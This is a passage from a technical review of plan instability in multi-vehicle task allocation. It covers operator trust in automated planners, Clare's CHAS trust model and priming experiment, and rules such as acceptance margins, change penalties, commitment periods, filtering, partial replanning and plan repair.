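An operator who can't find out why a plan changed still has to decide how far to trust the planner. Clare takes three bases of trust in automation from Lee and See's 2004 paper. Predictability is how well a person can anticipate what the automation will do, dependability is how consistently it behaves, and reliability is how well it performs now and has performed in the past. Frequent replanning can make the planner more reliable but less predictable and dependable. Even if each new plan is better than the last and the mission benefits, the operator may not know where the aircraft will be in five minutes.

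Reversals are especially hard to judge. Suppose the rotary-wing aircraft heads for a boat in the north, turns south two minutes later to search, and then turns back toward the boat. Both turns may have been right if the boat seemed to be leaving the area and then changed course. But the operator would see the same turns if the turn south was based on a bad position report and the turn back corrected it, or if the turn south was right and the turn back was a mistake. The review screen shows only that the planner scores the new plan higher, which is true in all three cases. An operator who can't tell a correction from an error might reasonably trust the planner less after either.

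An operator may trust a planner that never changes its plan simply because it is predictable. If that plan leaves an inlet unsearched for the whole mission, the vehicles will still do what the operator expects, and nothing on the map will prompt the operator to check the plan. If replanning makes an aircraft turn around, the operator at least has a reason to ask what the planner is doing.

Some evidence suggests that operators who are more satisfied with a planner do not always perform better. In the experiment with event-triggered prompts, operators rated their satisfaction with the planner's schedules after each mission, which Clare uses as a rough measure of trust. Operators were less satisfied in the 11 missions with the most area searched than in the 26 with the least (*p* = 0.007). Satisfied operators may have done less to help the planner, or inattentive operators may have noticed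 fewer of its faults.

### What operators complained about

Clare reported in 2010 that the planner frustrated about 35 percent of the participants in the fixed-interval experiment, based on surveys taken after each mission. These participants did not always understand what the planner was doing, and a few wanted to change how it worked. One wrote that it was "not very smart" and did not share the operator's priorities. Another complained that "the algorithm does its own thing most of the time."

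None of these reasons is explicitly about plans changing too often. Doing "its own thing" could equally describe vehicles that swapped tasks without warning or a stable plan with the wrong priorities. Clare treated the complaints as a conflict over goals, then tested a version of the planner that let operators change the criteria it used to score plans.

Comments from a later experiment with 48 people bear more directly on predictability. One operator reported losing trust "every time I saw a path on the screen" that was unexpected. Others lost trust when the planner left out tasks they had expected it to assign. Forty-two percent wrote that their trust fell during the missions, 17 percent that it rose, and 21 percent that it both rose and fell.

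In the same experiment, 35 percent wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves. The figure matches the one in the earlier study, but the complaint is different. This complaint suggests that people judge the planner partly by what each vehicle does, although the designers of OPS-USERS wanted them to think about tasks. An operator who expects only that some vehicle will track the boat has no reason to be surprised when two aircraft swap, but many operators evidently expected a particular vehicle to do it.

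Visible changes did not always reduce trust. One participant reported trusting the planner more after seeing how the assignments changed when the operator changed the planner's priorities. In that case the operator could see the reason for the change. Clare recommends that planners give reasons for their decisions, because an unexpected choice can confuse operators and lower their trust even when the choice is better by some measure.

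Many participants in the search-and-rescue experiment with 24 robots made a similar complaint in interviews. They said they could not trust the planner because robots kept returning to places they had already explored while others went unsearched. Operators also spent more time steering robots by hand in later missions (*p* < 0.001). Clare takes this as a sign of falling trust, though practice could also have made people more willing to steer.

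### Clare's model of trust and intervention

The computer simulation that Clare fitted to the high-load missions is called the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling model (CHAS). It represents trust as part of a feedback loop. The simulated operator watches how fast the vehicles search new ground, notices changes after a delay, and compares the perceived rate with an expected one:

gap = (expected rate − perceived rate) ÷ expected rate

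A larger gap makes the planner seem less capable, and perceived capability falls steeply as the gap grows from zero to about 30 percent. Trust then moves gradually toward perceived capability. Clare includes this delay because earlier studies found that people do not necessarily lose trust at once after an error, and can be slow to regain it after a severe failure. The rule is:

change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) ÷ time constant

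Suppose an operator expects the vehicles to search four map squares a second but sees them search three, a gap of 25 percent. If trust is at 80 percent when perceived capability drops to 40 percent, and the time constant is two minutes, trust will fall to about 55 percent after two minutes and 45 percent after four.

As trust falls, the operator reviews plans more often and creates more search tasks, which speed up the search and narrow the gap. In the model, an operator who creates fewer than 2.5 search tasks every two minutes makes the search slower than with the planner alone.

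In a second loop, the operator's expectations drift toward the search rate they perceive. If the vehicles search slowly but at a constant rate, expectations fall to match it. The gap between expected and perceived performance then closes, and trust can recover undeservedly, since the planner is no better. Rising performance raises expectations, so a later slowdown is more disappointing.

The third loop represents overload. Once utilization passes about 70 percent, interventions become less useful, and at 100 percent they have no benefit. The search slows, which lowers trust further and leads to more interventions and a higher workload. With settings fitted to the average operator, the simulated vehicles searched the most area when initial trust was between about 25 and 50 percent. Operators with less trust overloaded themselves, while those with more rarely intervened. Clare notes that these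 percentages have no practical meaning outside the model.

In CHAS, the simulated operator can also lose trust in a planner that is working as well as ever. As the map fills up, vehicles moving at the same speed find less new ground, and once they have covered half the map they search new squares half as fast. If the operator's expectations adjust slowly, trust falls as the search slows.

CHAS's main limitation for studying plan churn is that it leaves out which vehicle does which task, so it can't represent a swap. It also has no measure of predictability. In the model, churn could therefore lower trust only by slowing the search.

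The model may also omit a feedback loop. Operators can respond to an unstable plan only by changing the tasks, which triggers reassignment, so distrust could cause more of the plan changes that produced it. Clare tried a version in which very frequent interventions directly harmed the vehicles' performance, and used a curve invented for demonstration to represent that harm. In that version, the area searched dropped sharply when initial trust was below 50 percent.

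### How well the model fits

Clare compared the CHAS model with the 60 missions that had event-triggered prompts. The table shows how much of the variation over time the model explained in the average mission of each group.

| Measure | All 60 missions | 26 missions with the least area searched | 11 missions with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Utilization | 50% | 68% | 70% |
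| Search tasks created | 40% | 1% | 35% |
| Reviews of a new plan | 4% | 0.1% | 4% |

The close fit for area searched is weak evidence about trust. Total area searched can only rise, and it rises more slowly as the map fills up, so many models would reproduce the curve. Clare fitted the same part of the model to a mission with an obedient operator who never intervened. With the human contribution set to zero, that part of the model explained 99 percent of the variation.

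The model is least accurate for reviews of new plans, the behavior most relevant to replanning. It reproduces the higher average review rate in the most successful missions, but almost none of the changes in that rate during a mission. Clare attributes this to the model's simple assumption that operators review plans in fixed proportion to search tasks. Real operators may also open the review screen because of an alert, a newly found target or a vehicle that has turned around.

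Operators also gave no trust ratings during these missions. Clare's software chose the initial trust, the speed at which trust changed and four other settings to match the model's output to the operators' behavior. The fit therefore shows that changes in trust could help explain that behavior, but other explanations might fit as well.

### Changing trust without changing the planner

*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) reports an experiment on priming, which means influencing people's attitudes before they begin a task. The details here come from Clare's 2013 account. Each of the 48 operators supervised two 20-minute missions. Before starting, one group read six favorable comments from earlier users, who had called the planner fast and smart. Another group read six unfavorable comments, and a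 third read none. Operators rated their trust every two minutes during the missions.

Clare used CHAS to predict the results. The planner was known to search poorly on its own, so operators who trusted it less should have intervened more and searched more area. The predicted search area was 68.6 percent of the map for the group that read unfavorable comments, 62.7 percent for those who read none, and 60.3 percent for those who read favorable ones.

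Across all 48 people, the comments made no detectable difference to the area searched (*p* = 0.984). The often-quoted 10 percent improvement comes from a later analysis of the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week. On average, the five gamers who had read unfavorable comments searched 66.0 percent of the map, and the six who had read favorable ones searched 59.6 percent (*p* = 0.086). Clare's related tests treat the 22 missions as independent, although only 11 people supervised them. If the test of area searched did the same, its *p*-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

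Gamers who read favorable comments began with 23 percent higher trust than gamers who read nothing, while unfavorable comments made no significant difference (*p* = 0.781). The result may therefore be stronger evidence that overselling a planner does harm than that telling people to expect less helps. Neither group differed significantly in area searched from those who read nothing.

The gamers did behave as Clare had predicted. Those who had read criticism opened the review screen more often than those who had read praise (*p* = 0.015) and created more search tasks (*p* = 0.036), with no significant increase in utilization. This supports the idea of calibrated trust, in which an operator relies on a planner as much as its performance warrants. The planner did not search well on its own, and the less trusting gamers helped it more. If it had searched well, the same distrust would probably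 have wasted their time.

Criticism also seems to have hurt performance among the participants as a whole. Operators destroyed a target by mistake, or before they had permission, in 14 missions, and in 11 of those the operator had read unfavorable comments. The group that read unfavorable comments was also 61 and 46 percent slower to answer two of the chat questions than the group that read praise. Clare suggests that these operators had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood an instruction about when they could fire.

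The experiment also included a graph meant to change operators' expectations during the mission. It showed the area they had searched so far, with a line marking either a high or a low level of past performance. CHAS predicted that the high line would raise expectations, lower trust and increase the area searched by 8 percent. Instead, operators who saw the high line reported lower expectations and were 30 percent less confident afterward. Their trust and the area they searched did not differ significantly from the low-line group's. One operator wrote that being below the line created a wish to "constantly change my plans."

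None of this shows that plan churn lowers trust. Everyone used the same planner, and the experimenters varied what people read and saw on the graph, not how often or how much the plan changed. Average trust fell during the missions (*p* < 0.001), but the vehicles also found new ground more slowly as the missions went on, and operators had more time to notice tasks the planner had left unassigned. The four-condition experiment suggested earlier could test the effect of churn if operators also rated their trust every few minutes.

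### Using trust to decide when to reallocate

Some designs estimate the operator's trust and use it to allocate tasks. *Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion Planning* (Liao, Wang and Zheng, 2018) proposes software that estimates a person's trust in each robot from the robot's performance, its risk of malfunction and the person's workload. The software then chooses the allocation with the highest total trust. When a robot completes an action, the software considers the estimated trust in that robot and asks the person whether to allow a reallocation. It uses the answer as evidence for its next estimate. Liao and colleagues demonstrated the method in a simulation with five robots.

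Wang, Shi and colleagues model trust in both directions, including how readily the vehicles or other agents should accept a person's commands. They use timing models to test whether a person and several agents can complete their shared schedule without too much or too little trust.

Requesting a reallocation at the end of an action means the operator doesn't have to watch a robot turn around halfway through a job. A designer could also limit requests to times when estimated trust is high, hoping the operator will then accept the change as a correction.

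But this could delay a change that the mission needs. Suppose an aircraft's camera begins to fail while it is tracking a boat. The operator's trust falls, so the software stops prompting the operator to reassign the boat. Trust can't recover until performance improves, which requires another aircraft to take over. In CHAS, trust could also recover if the operator came to expect less, but that would be worse. Operators are also most likely to approve a bad plan without checking it when their trust is high.

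The software's estimate of trust may also be wrong, since an operator may accept a reallocation because there is no time to examine it, and the software could count this as trust. A participant in Clare's experiment wrote that when a lot was happening it was "easier to just trust" the planner. In Liao and colleagues' model, accepting a reallocation also moves the trust estimates for the chosen robots and for other equally capable robots in opposite directions. If the chosen robot's estimate rises, the software becomes more likely to choose it again, and another robot could lose work without having made a mistake.

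It would be safer to use the estimate to change how the software presents a reallocation than to decide whether it requests one. The software could add a short reason or show which parts of the old plan remain when trust seems low, and point out what the new plan gives up when trust seems high. Urgent changes, such as replacing the aircraft with the failing camera, would go to the operator immediately in either case.

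## Rules that keep the current plan unless a new one is clearly better

Software that adopts every higher-scoring plan will replace a plan that works even when the gain is too small to notice. Cummings and colleagues point out that automated planners treat a plan as better even if its score is only 1 percent higher. People often satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough, and Cummings and colleagues argue that such a plan may be just as good for the people the mission serves. The score also only approximates what matters, so a predicted gain of 1 percent may not be real.

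Designers have four main ways to stop a planner from switching plans for small gains. They can require a minimum gain, penalize each reassignment, fix the next few actions for a set time, or smooth the data and the plans. All of these make plan changes less frequent, but any of them can also keep a plan in place when it should have been replaced.

### Acceptance margins

With an acceptance margin of *m*, the planner follows this rule:

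switch only if (new plan's score − current plan's score) is greater than *m*

In the earlier example, a planner that updated once a second and required no margin switched between two equally good plans 30 times a minute. Suppose a new plan must instead beat the current one by a margin of two standard deviations of the error in the estimated gap between them. At each update, the plan not in use then has a 2.3 percent chance of appearing that much better, and the rate falls to about 1.4 switches a minute.

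The table gives the results for other margins, again assuming independent, normally distributed errors. In the last two columns, one plan is truly better by one standard deviation.

| Margin, in standard deviations | Switches per minute between equal plans | Average updates before switching to the better plan | Long-run share of time on the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.2 | 84% |
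| One | 9.5 | 2 | 96% |
| Two | 1.4 | 6.3 | 99% |
| Three | 0.08 | 44 | 99.9% |

A margin can therefore improve the planner's choices as well as make them more stable. Without one, the planner adopts the worse plan whenever it looks better, which happens at 16 percent of updates. However, a margin also slows the planner's response. A wait of 6.3 updates is about six seconds for a planner that runs every second, but more than three minutes for one that runs every 30 seconds. If an error persists, such as when the software keeps estimating a boat's position too far north, the planner may keep the worse plan for as long as the error lasts.

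Even with perfect data, a margin can keep a worse plan in place. With a 10 percent margin, the threshold for prompts in the original OPS-USERS testbed, the fleet can keep a plan worth 100 when one worth almost 110 is available, losing about 9 percent of the possible value.

A percentage margin also makes the planner less responsive as the plan grows. If every task adds the same amount to the score, adding one to a five-task plan raises the score by 20 percent, but adding one to a 20-task plan raises it by only 5 percent. With a 10 percent margin, the planner would accept the first change and reject the second, although both new tasks are worth the same. A margin in fixed units of mission value avoids this problem.

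To choose the margin, designers need to know the error in the difference between two plans' scores, which can be much smaller than the error in either score. If two plans handle eight of ten tasks the same way, errors in the value of those eight tasks affect both scores equally and cancel out. Having more alternatives also makes it more likely that an equally good plan will look much better by luck. With nine alternatives instead of one, the switching rate could be up to nine times as high.

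An acceptance margin also requires something to compare the two plans' totals. The vehicles in OPS-USERS don't make that comparison when they bid, so a larger margin could reduce the number of prompts while the aircraft on the map swap tasks as often as before.

### Change penalties

A change penalty takes account of how much a new plan would disrupt the old one:

adjusted score = mission value − λ × (number of changed assignments)

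The penalty for moving one task is λ (lambda), in units of mission value. The table compares two new plans with the current one when λ is 2.

| Plan | Gain in mission value | Changed assignments | Gain after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large change | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Small change | 4 | 1 | +2 |

The planner chooses the small change, which provides two thirds of the available gain and gives the operator one reassignment to follow instead of four. With an acceptance margin of 5, the planner would have chosen the large change, because a margin doesn't account for how many tasks move.

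The drawback is that the planner rejects a better plan if it gains less than λ per changed assignment. With λ at 2, a plan that moves ten tasks has to gain more than 20. The penalty is also weakest when only one assignment would change. An aircraft that keeps switching between two equally valuable boats changes one assignment at a time, so the penalty acts as a margin of only 2. If the error in the estimated difference in their values has a standard deviation of 2, the aircraft will still switch 9.5 times a minute.

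Small changes can also add up. *Task assignment algorithms for teams of UAVs in dynamic environments* analyzes a strict limit on how many selected targets a planner may replace at each update. If the plan includes 20 targets and the limit is two, at least 18 of the original targets remain after one update and 16 after two, but there may be none left after ten. With four vehicles, one task each and a limit of one change, the whole plan could be different after four updates. An operator who approved the plan a minute ago would then recognize none of the assignments on the map. Penalizing differences from the plan the operator last saw, instead of the plan from the last update, would slow this drift.

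A strict limit may also rule out every workable plan. If two vehicles fail at once and the planner may change only one assignment, the planner cannot produce a valid plan. The thesis therefore replaces the limit with a penalty that discourages large changes but still allows them.

Bertuccelli and colleagues adapt the penalty to CBBA by turning it into a bonus. A vehicle adds a fixed amount to its score for any task that was in its previous bundle. If the number of tasks stays the same, rewarding each kept assignment ranks plans in the same order as penalizing each changed one. Vehicles can apply the bonus without knowing the team's total, and the bonus preserves diminishing marginal gain, so the bidding still ends.

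They tested the bonus in the simulation where an aircraft had switched among three targets and settled on the wrong one. With the bonus, the aircraft's path changed only slightly at the start, and it settled on the right target. In another example, the assignments settled into the best possible division of the targets by the fourth time step. These preliminary results come from small examples, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

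A bonus can also make the result worse, as the earlier auction between A, B and C shows. A holds task T1, B holds T4, and B's value for T1 then rises. The table compares the total mission value when the vehicles rerun the auction from scratch and when they add a bonus of 6 for tasks they already hold. Keeping the current plan gives a total of 80.

| B's new value for T1 | Total without a bonus | Total with a bonus of 6 |
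|---|---|---|
| 51 | 75 | 80 |
| 55 | 79 | 80 |
| 58 | 82 | 78 |
| 61 | 85 | 81 |

When B's value for T1 is 55, the bonus raises A's bid from 50 to 56, so A keeps T1 and the fleet avoids a harmful swap. When B's value is 58, B outbids A and takes T1. The bonus also raises B's bid for T4 from 20 to 26, which beats C's 24, so B ends up with both tasks and A with none. The team's total is then 2 points lower than under the old plan. A central planner that subtracted 6 for each changed assignment would have kept the old plan, but the auction applies the bonus to each bid separately, without checking the team's total.

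### Commitment periods

A commitment period fixes a vehicle's next action, or its next few, for a set time *T*:

allow a change only if the time since the last change is at least *T*

If the commitment period *T* is 30 seconds, a planner that updates every second will switch between two equal plans about twice a minute instead of 30 times. Adding an acceptance margin of two standard deviations reduces this to about 0.8 times a minute. The commitment period caps switching at two a minute however large the errors are, so designers can set it without knowing their size.

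Committing a vehicle to its current task can delay its response to a new target. At 36 meters a second, an aircraft flies about 1.1 kilometers during a 30-second commitment. If an important target appears directly behind it just after the commitment begins, it flies that distance the wrong way and then has to fly back, which wastes a minute. If the target appears at a random moment during the commitment, the average waste is half a minute. A commitment can also outlast its purpose, for example when another vehicle has already visited the assigned target.

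Factories have long used a similar rule. A master production schedule lists which products a factory will finish and when. One revision to it can change the orders for many parts, a problem that production planners call nervousness. *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* tested five remedies in simulations. Under most conditions, the best were freezing the schedule within the planning horizon and adding a cost for changing it. Keeping safety stock was not a cost-effective way to prevent changes.

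In the simulations in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, freezing up to half of the planning horizon had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs under a wide range of conditions. Freezing particular orders worked better than freezing everything within a period. The equivalent for a vehicle would be to commit to a task until it is done, rather than for a fixed time such as 30 seconds. The satellites that may not change targets while rotating follow this kind of rule.

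These results may be too optimistic for a fleet that is searching for moving targets. The comparison of five remedies left out uncertain demand, which is the closest factory equivalent of targets that appear without warning. *Freezing the master production schedule under single resource constraint and demand uncertainty* (2003) included both uncertain demand and a capacity limit, and found that the choice of freezing rule significantly affected total cost. A factory may also be able to fill a surprise order from stock while its schedule is frozen, but a fleet can't store tracking time, so it would have to keep a vehicle in reserve.

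A planner with a commitment period can replan as often as one without. Benton and coauthors explain that factories set how often to replan separately from how much of the plan to freeze. A fleet's software could recompute the plan every second but revise only the tasks after each vehicle's current one. This would avoid changing the part of the plan that an operator watching the map is most likely to notice.

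### Filtering

Filtering reduces churn by smoothing either the data that go into the planner or the assignments that come out. A common way to smooth data is an exponential moving average, which moves the old estimate part of the way toward each new measurement:

new estimate = *a* × (new measurement) + (1 − *a*) × (old estimate)

If *a* is 0.2 and the errors are independent, the random error in the estimate eventually falls to a third of the error in a single measurement. But the estimate lags behind real changes. After a target's value jumps, the estimate reflects about half of the change after three updates and about 90 percent after ten. Ten updates take ten seconds if measurements arrive every second, and 100 seconds if they arrive every ten seconds.

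Smoothing alone does little when two plans are equally good, because their smoothed scores still cross. With *a* at 0.2, the planner in the earlier example would switch about 12 times a minute instead of 30. Smoothing mainly helps by letting the planner use a smaller acceptance margin. A margin a third as large as before would keep the rate below 1.4 switches a minute.

*Task assignment algorithms for teams of UAVs in dynamic environments* describes filter-embedded task assignment, which filters the assignments instead. The simplest version lets each assignment change at most once in a set number of updates, in effect giving each its own commitment period. In a test, the planner chose two of four equally valuable targets 30 times, with random errors in their values. Holding each choice for three or five updates made the plan change less often, but the errors still affected which targets the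 planner chose.

In a more selective version, the planner computes two plans at each update. One is the best plan according to the latest data, and the other is the plan the fleet will follow. The planner keeps track of which assignments have been changing in the unfiltered plan and charges more for changing those:

penalty for changing an assignment = weighted sum of its recent changes in the unfiltered plan

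The penalty for changing an assignment gives recent changes more weight than old ones. Suppose the weights for the last three updates are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Changing an assignment now would carry a penalty of 0.7 if it had changed at all three updates, and no penalty if it had stayed the same. The fleet can therefore respond to a lasting change in a target's value without reacting to every brief fluctuation.

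The thesis tested this version with four targets worth 5 each and random errors of up to 0.5 in either direction. One target's value rose by 0.7 at the seventh update and fell by 1.4 at the sixteenth. The filtered plan followed the noise much less closely than the unfiltered plan, but still responded to both real changes. In a larger simulation with 20 vehicles, 40 targets and 100 updates, successive plans were much more alike with the filter than without it.

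These tests measured how stable the plans were, but not how much value was lost by using the filter. In the four-target example, the loss could not have been large, because choosing the wrong pair of targets would have lost only about 7 percent of the available value. The loss would be greater if a filter delayed the response to a much more valuable target.

The method also treats real changes as noise when they are too fast to follow. If a boat keeps moving in and out of a harbor that the aircraft can't enter, each change in the boat's value is correct, but the filter will make the planner react more slowly to all of them.

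*Robust and decentralized task assignment algorithms for UAVs* (Alighanbari, 2007) combined the filter with robust planning, which favors plans that still work reasonably well if the estimates are wrong. The combination performed better than either method alone. Robust planning reduces the harm from errors within each plan, while the filter limits how much those errors change the plan between updates.

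### Combining the rules

A designer can also leave these rules off until churn begins. Howard proposes that a robot monitor its own planning for churn. When it detects churn, the robot commits to the first steps of its current plan and accepts a new plan only if that plan is better by a set margin.

Howard addresses a related problem, in which a robot keeps changing its next move. The robot smooths its most variable cost estimates, and if two routes are within about 1 to 3 percent of each other, it keeps the first step it had already chosen. It also breaks exact ties the same way every time and replans less often when it has no new observations.

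Howard's proposals concern the path of one robot through a grid, so they don't show how well the combination would work for a fleet. A single robot that commits to a slightly longer route affects only itself, but in a fleet, B's commitment to T4 also stops C from taking it, which may affect what C chooses next.

### Emergencies and exceptions

The main danger of these rules is that they can keep a plan in place after an emergency. Suppose a plan was worth 100 when the fleet adopted it. An aircraft then fails, which reduces the plan's value to 60, and the best replacement is worth 85. If the software compares the replacement with the old score of 100, the replacement looks 15 points worse and the fleet keeps its current plan. Scoring both plans with the latest data makes the replacement 25 points better, which is enough to exceed any reasonable margin for switching. The planner therefore has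 to rescore the current plan at every update, even during a commitment period when it can't change the plan.

Rescoring the current plan isn't enough if the score leaves out danger to the vehicles. A plan that sends an aircraft past a newly discovered missile site may score almost as well as before, because it would still complete every task if the aircraft survived. Safety limits therefore have to be separate conditions that a plan must meet, whatever its score.

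Change penalties cause a different problem when a vehicle is lost. In the earlier example, a plan that gained 6 by changing four assignments scored −2 after the penalty. If those four assignments were the lost vehicle's tasks, the planner would reject the new plan and leave all four undone. The planner shouldn't penalize changes that the loss has made unavoidable.

The table lists an exception for each rule.

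| Rule | How it can hold a bad plan in place | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance margin | One critical task is a small share of the total score | Check critical tasks and safety limits separately |
| Change penalty | Replacing a lost vehicle takes many changes | Don't charge for reassigning its tasks |
| Commitment period | The emergency begins just after a commitment does | End the commitment if the action is unsafe, impossible or no longer needed |
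| Filtering | Smoothed data lag behind the event, or a disputed assignment has a high penalty | Use the latest data and remove the penalty once the event is confirmed |

The exception for filtering matters most when two aircraft have been closely matched for the same boat. The unfiltered plan will have switched the task between them often, so switching it again carries a high penalty. If the aircraft that currently has the task loses its camera, the other needs to take over, but that change has one of the highest penalties in the plan.

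Howard proposes that a single robot abandon its commitment early if the predicted risk is too high, if a new plan's gain is well above the normal margin, or if new observations show that the options are no longer nearly equal. In the second case, with a normal margin of 5 and a multiplier of 3, the gain would have to be at least 15.

Exceptions can bring churn back if noisy data trigger them. Vehicles on a search mission make new observations constantly, so an exception for any new observation would cancel almost every commitment. False alarms are harder to handle because waiting for confirmation can be dangerous. One solution is to make leaving a dangerous route easier than returning to it. For example, an aircraft could turn away at the first sign of a missile site but go back only after 30 seconds without another detection. A false alarm would then cause one detour instead of a series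 of turns.

The operator's decisions may also need an exception to the change penalty. Suppose the operator approves a search task in the north, and the planner would have to move two other tasks to fit it in. If the penalty is high, the planner might leave the search task unassigned to preserve the old plan. In Clare's experiments, omissions like this lowered some operators' trust in the planner. The planner could waive the penalty for changes that the new task requires and still apply it to any others.

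## Replanning only what an event affects

Another way to protect the rest of a plan is to replan only the tasks an event affects. When a new target appears near one aircraft, most of the fleet's other tasks may be unrelated to it, and reconsidering them can cause unnecessary changes. Partial replanning reconsiders only some of the existing assignments. Plan repair changes the current plan just enough to make it workable again. Event-triggered replanning keeps the plan unchanged until a defined event occurs.

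### Resetting part of each bundle

The two restart rules compared earlier either keep every bundle or clear them all. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Buckman, How and Choi, proposes a method between these extremes called CBBA with Partial Replanning (CBBA-PR).

When a new task appears, the vehicles release a chosen number of existing tasks, mark them as having no winner, and then bid as usual on those tasks and the new one. In the local version, each vehicle releases the last few tasks in its own bundle. In the team version, the vehicles release the tasks with the lowest winning bids across the fleet. The vehicles have already agreed on the winning bids, so each can work out which tasks to release without further messages.

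A vehicle has to release tasks from the end of its bundle, for the same reason that when it loses a task, it also gives up the ones it added afterwards. Otherwise, the fleet might never settle on a conflict-free plan.

The number of released tasks controls how long the bidding can take. Let *D* be the network diameter, the largest number of radio links a message must cross to get from one vehicle to another. The number of bidding rounds grows at worst in proportion to *D* if the vehicles reset nothing, and to *D* times the number of tasks if they reset everything. In the team version, it grows with *D* times the number of released tasks. A designer can therefore start from the time available:

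tasks to release = time available ÷ (*D* × time per round)

The fleet can release ten tasks if it has two seconds available, each round takes a tenth of a second and the diameter is two. If only vehicles in direct contact with one another took part, the diameter would be one and they could release 20.

The local version does not guarantee this. If a vehicle has only one task and that task had the highest bid in the fleet, releasing it may reopen the whole plan. In the example with A, B and C, A and B hold one task each, so releasing one task per vehicle resets the whole plan.

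Buckman and colleagues simulated eight drones with 80 tasks in 100 random layouts. After the drones had agreed on a plan, eight new tasks appeared one at a time, and the partial methods began by releasing 24 existing tasks. A full reset took the most rounds, no reset took the fewest, and the team version fell in between. The local version was faster than a full reset on average but took just as long in some runs. Partial resets usually scored better than no reset and closer to a full reset. The differences in score varied widely between runs because a full reset is also greedy and sometimes misses the better plan.

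Replanning speed matters little in a fleet as small as the one in OPS-USERS. The team version appeals to a supervisor because it limits how much of the plan can change. If the values of existing tasks stay the same, only released tasks can move to a different vehicle, so at least 56 of the 80 would stay with the same vehicle. Buckman and colleagues measured bidding rounds and scores but did not count how many tasks changed vehicle.

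Even a small reset can cause an obvious change on the map. The last task added to an aircraft's bundle may be the next stop on its route, so releasing that task could make the aircraft turn around immediately. The designer can prevent this by keeping each vehicle's next stop out of the auction.

### What it costs to reset nothing

Keeping every vehicle's current bundle of tasks gives the steadiest plan, but sometimes no vehicle can bid for a new task. For example, if a fleet's only armed aircraft has a full bundle, no vehicle can bid for a newly found hostile target. *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic, Time-Sensitive Tasks* (Buckman, 2018) describes this problem and a less obvious one, a bias toward putting new tasks at the end of a route.

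Suppose tasks lose 5 percent of their remaining value for each minute of waiting. An aircraft is due to reach five tasks, worth 10 points each, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes. A new task worth 15 points then appears two minutes away in the other direction and two minutes from the last stop on the route. If the aircraft goes there first, it earns 13.5 points for the new task, but the four-minute round trip reduces the value of the other five by 6.9, for a net gain of 6.6. Going there last earns 8.1 points without delaying the other tasks, so the aircraft leaves the most valuable task until minute 12.

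If all six tasks had been available from the start, the aircraft would have bid 13.5 for the valuable one before adding any others to its bundle, and other vehicles could have taken some of the rest. Resetting part of the bundle allows some of this reordering and reassignment.

Resetting too much causes problems when tasks arrive quickly. Buckman points out that if new tasks appear faster than the fleet can replan, the vehicles may never carry out a plan. If they set off before agreeing on a plan, they may arrive at tasks that another vehicle has already done.

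### Repairing a plan instead of replacing it

Partial replanning still uses an auction, whereas plan repair starts from the part of the plan that has stopped working. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared a repair method with planning from scratch and found that repair kept more of the old plan and could produce the new one more efficiently. Researchers still cite this result as a reason to repair plans, for example in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025).

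The original repair method could handle changed goals but could respond to a changed situation only before the plan began. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) extended it to disruptions partway through a plan and introduced a second repair method. On more than 700 problems from three standard planning domains, repair again needed less computing than replanning and changed less of the plan.

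Their own method, SHOPFIXER, works on plans that break large jobs into smaller steps. As it builds a plan, it records which earlier step or fact each step depends on. Suppose an aircraft must search an inlet and then refuel, and the planner has broken "refuel" into flying to the north base and taking on fuel there. If the north base closes, SHOPFIXER finds the first step that depended on it and replans from the job that step belongs to. The aircraft might refuel in the south instead, but the inlet search, which comes earlier, stays the same. If no remaining step needs the north base, the plan doesn't change.

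The method sometimes repairs more than it needs to. If a step can use either of two radio masts, SHOPFIXER records only one, so losing that mast can reopen a step that would still have worked.

Goldman and colleagues value stability because, they write, radical changes after trivial upsets confuse users. Their experiments compared plans and computing effort, not user confusion. They tested general planning problems, so the savings might be larger or smaller for a fleet that divides tasks by auction.

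The measure of stability matters too. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, point out that the measure Fox and colleagues used counts actions that disappear from the plan and actions that are new to it, but ignores their order, so it misses a reversed route just as the rate of scheme change does. Patrón and Birch instead find the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order and count everything outside it:

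plan difference = (missing actions + extra actions) ÷ (total actions in both plans)

If a route changes from 1, 2, 3 to 3, 2, 1, the longest shared sequence is a single action. Two actions are missing and two are extra, so the difference is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Patrón and Birch combine this figure with a comparison of the two plans' expected outcomes, which distinguishes a detour from a change that leaves a target unvisited.

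Repair suits delays particularly well. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (Calvo and Capitán, 2024) describes software that plans inspections by teams of drones that have to recharge during the mission. Some tasks need several drones at once, and in others one drone takes over from another, so a late drone can hold up the rest. The software repairs the plan when a drone is delayed. It computes a whole new plan if the repair fails, a drone breaks down or new tasks arrive.

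Suppose two drones are due to inspect a tower together at minute 10, and one is running two minutes late. The software can move the inspection to minute 12 without changing any assignments, provided the waiting drone has enough battery and the tower's deadline allows it. If the waiting drone can wait only one minute, the software has to replan.

With this division of work, the plan would not stay stable in OPS-USERS, because new tracking tasks appear throughout the mission and each would require a completely new plan. A fleet like that could repair delays in the same way, but use a partial reset for new tasks and replan fully only after breakdowns and failed repairs.

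### Waiting for an event

Event-triggered methods try to avoid replanning when nothing important has happened. In the method developed by Aznar and colleagues, a robot that needs a target checks four conditions before it exchanges bids with its neighbors:

- It has just made a new plan.
- Its bid for its main task has changed by more than a set amount.
- It could outbid the current winner of a task by more than a set margin.
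- Too much time has passed since its last exchange.

A robot that already has a valid target skips these checks, but a robot without one may still outbid it for that target. The supervisor would then see the first robot abandon the target.

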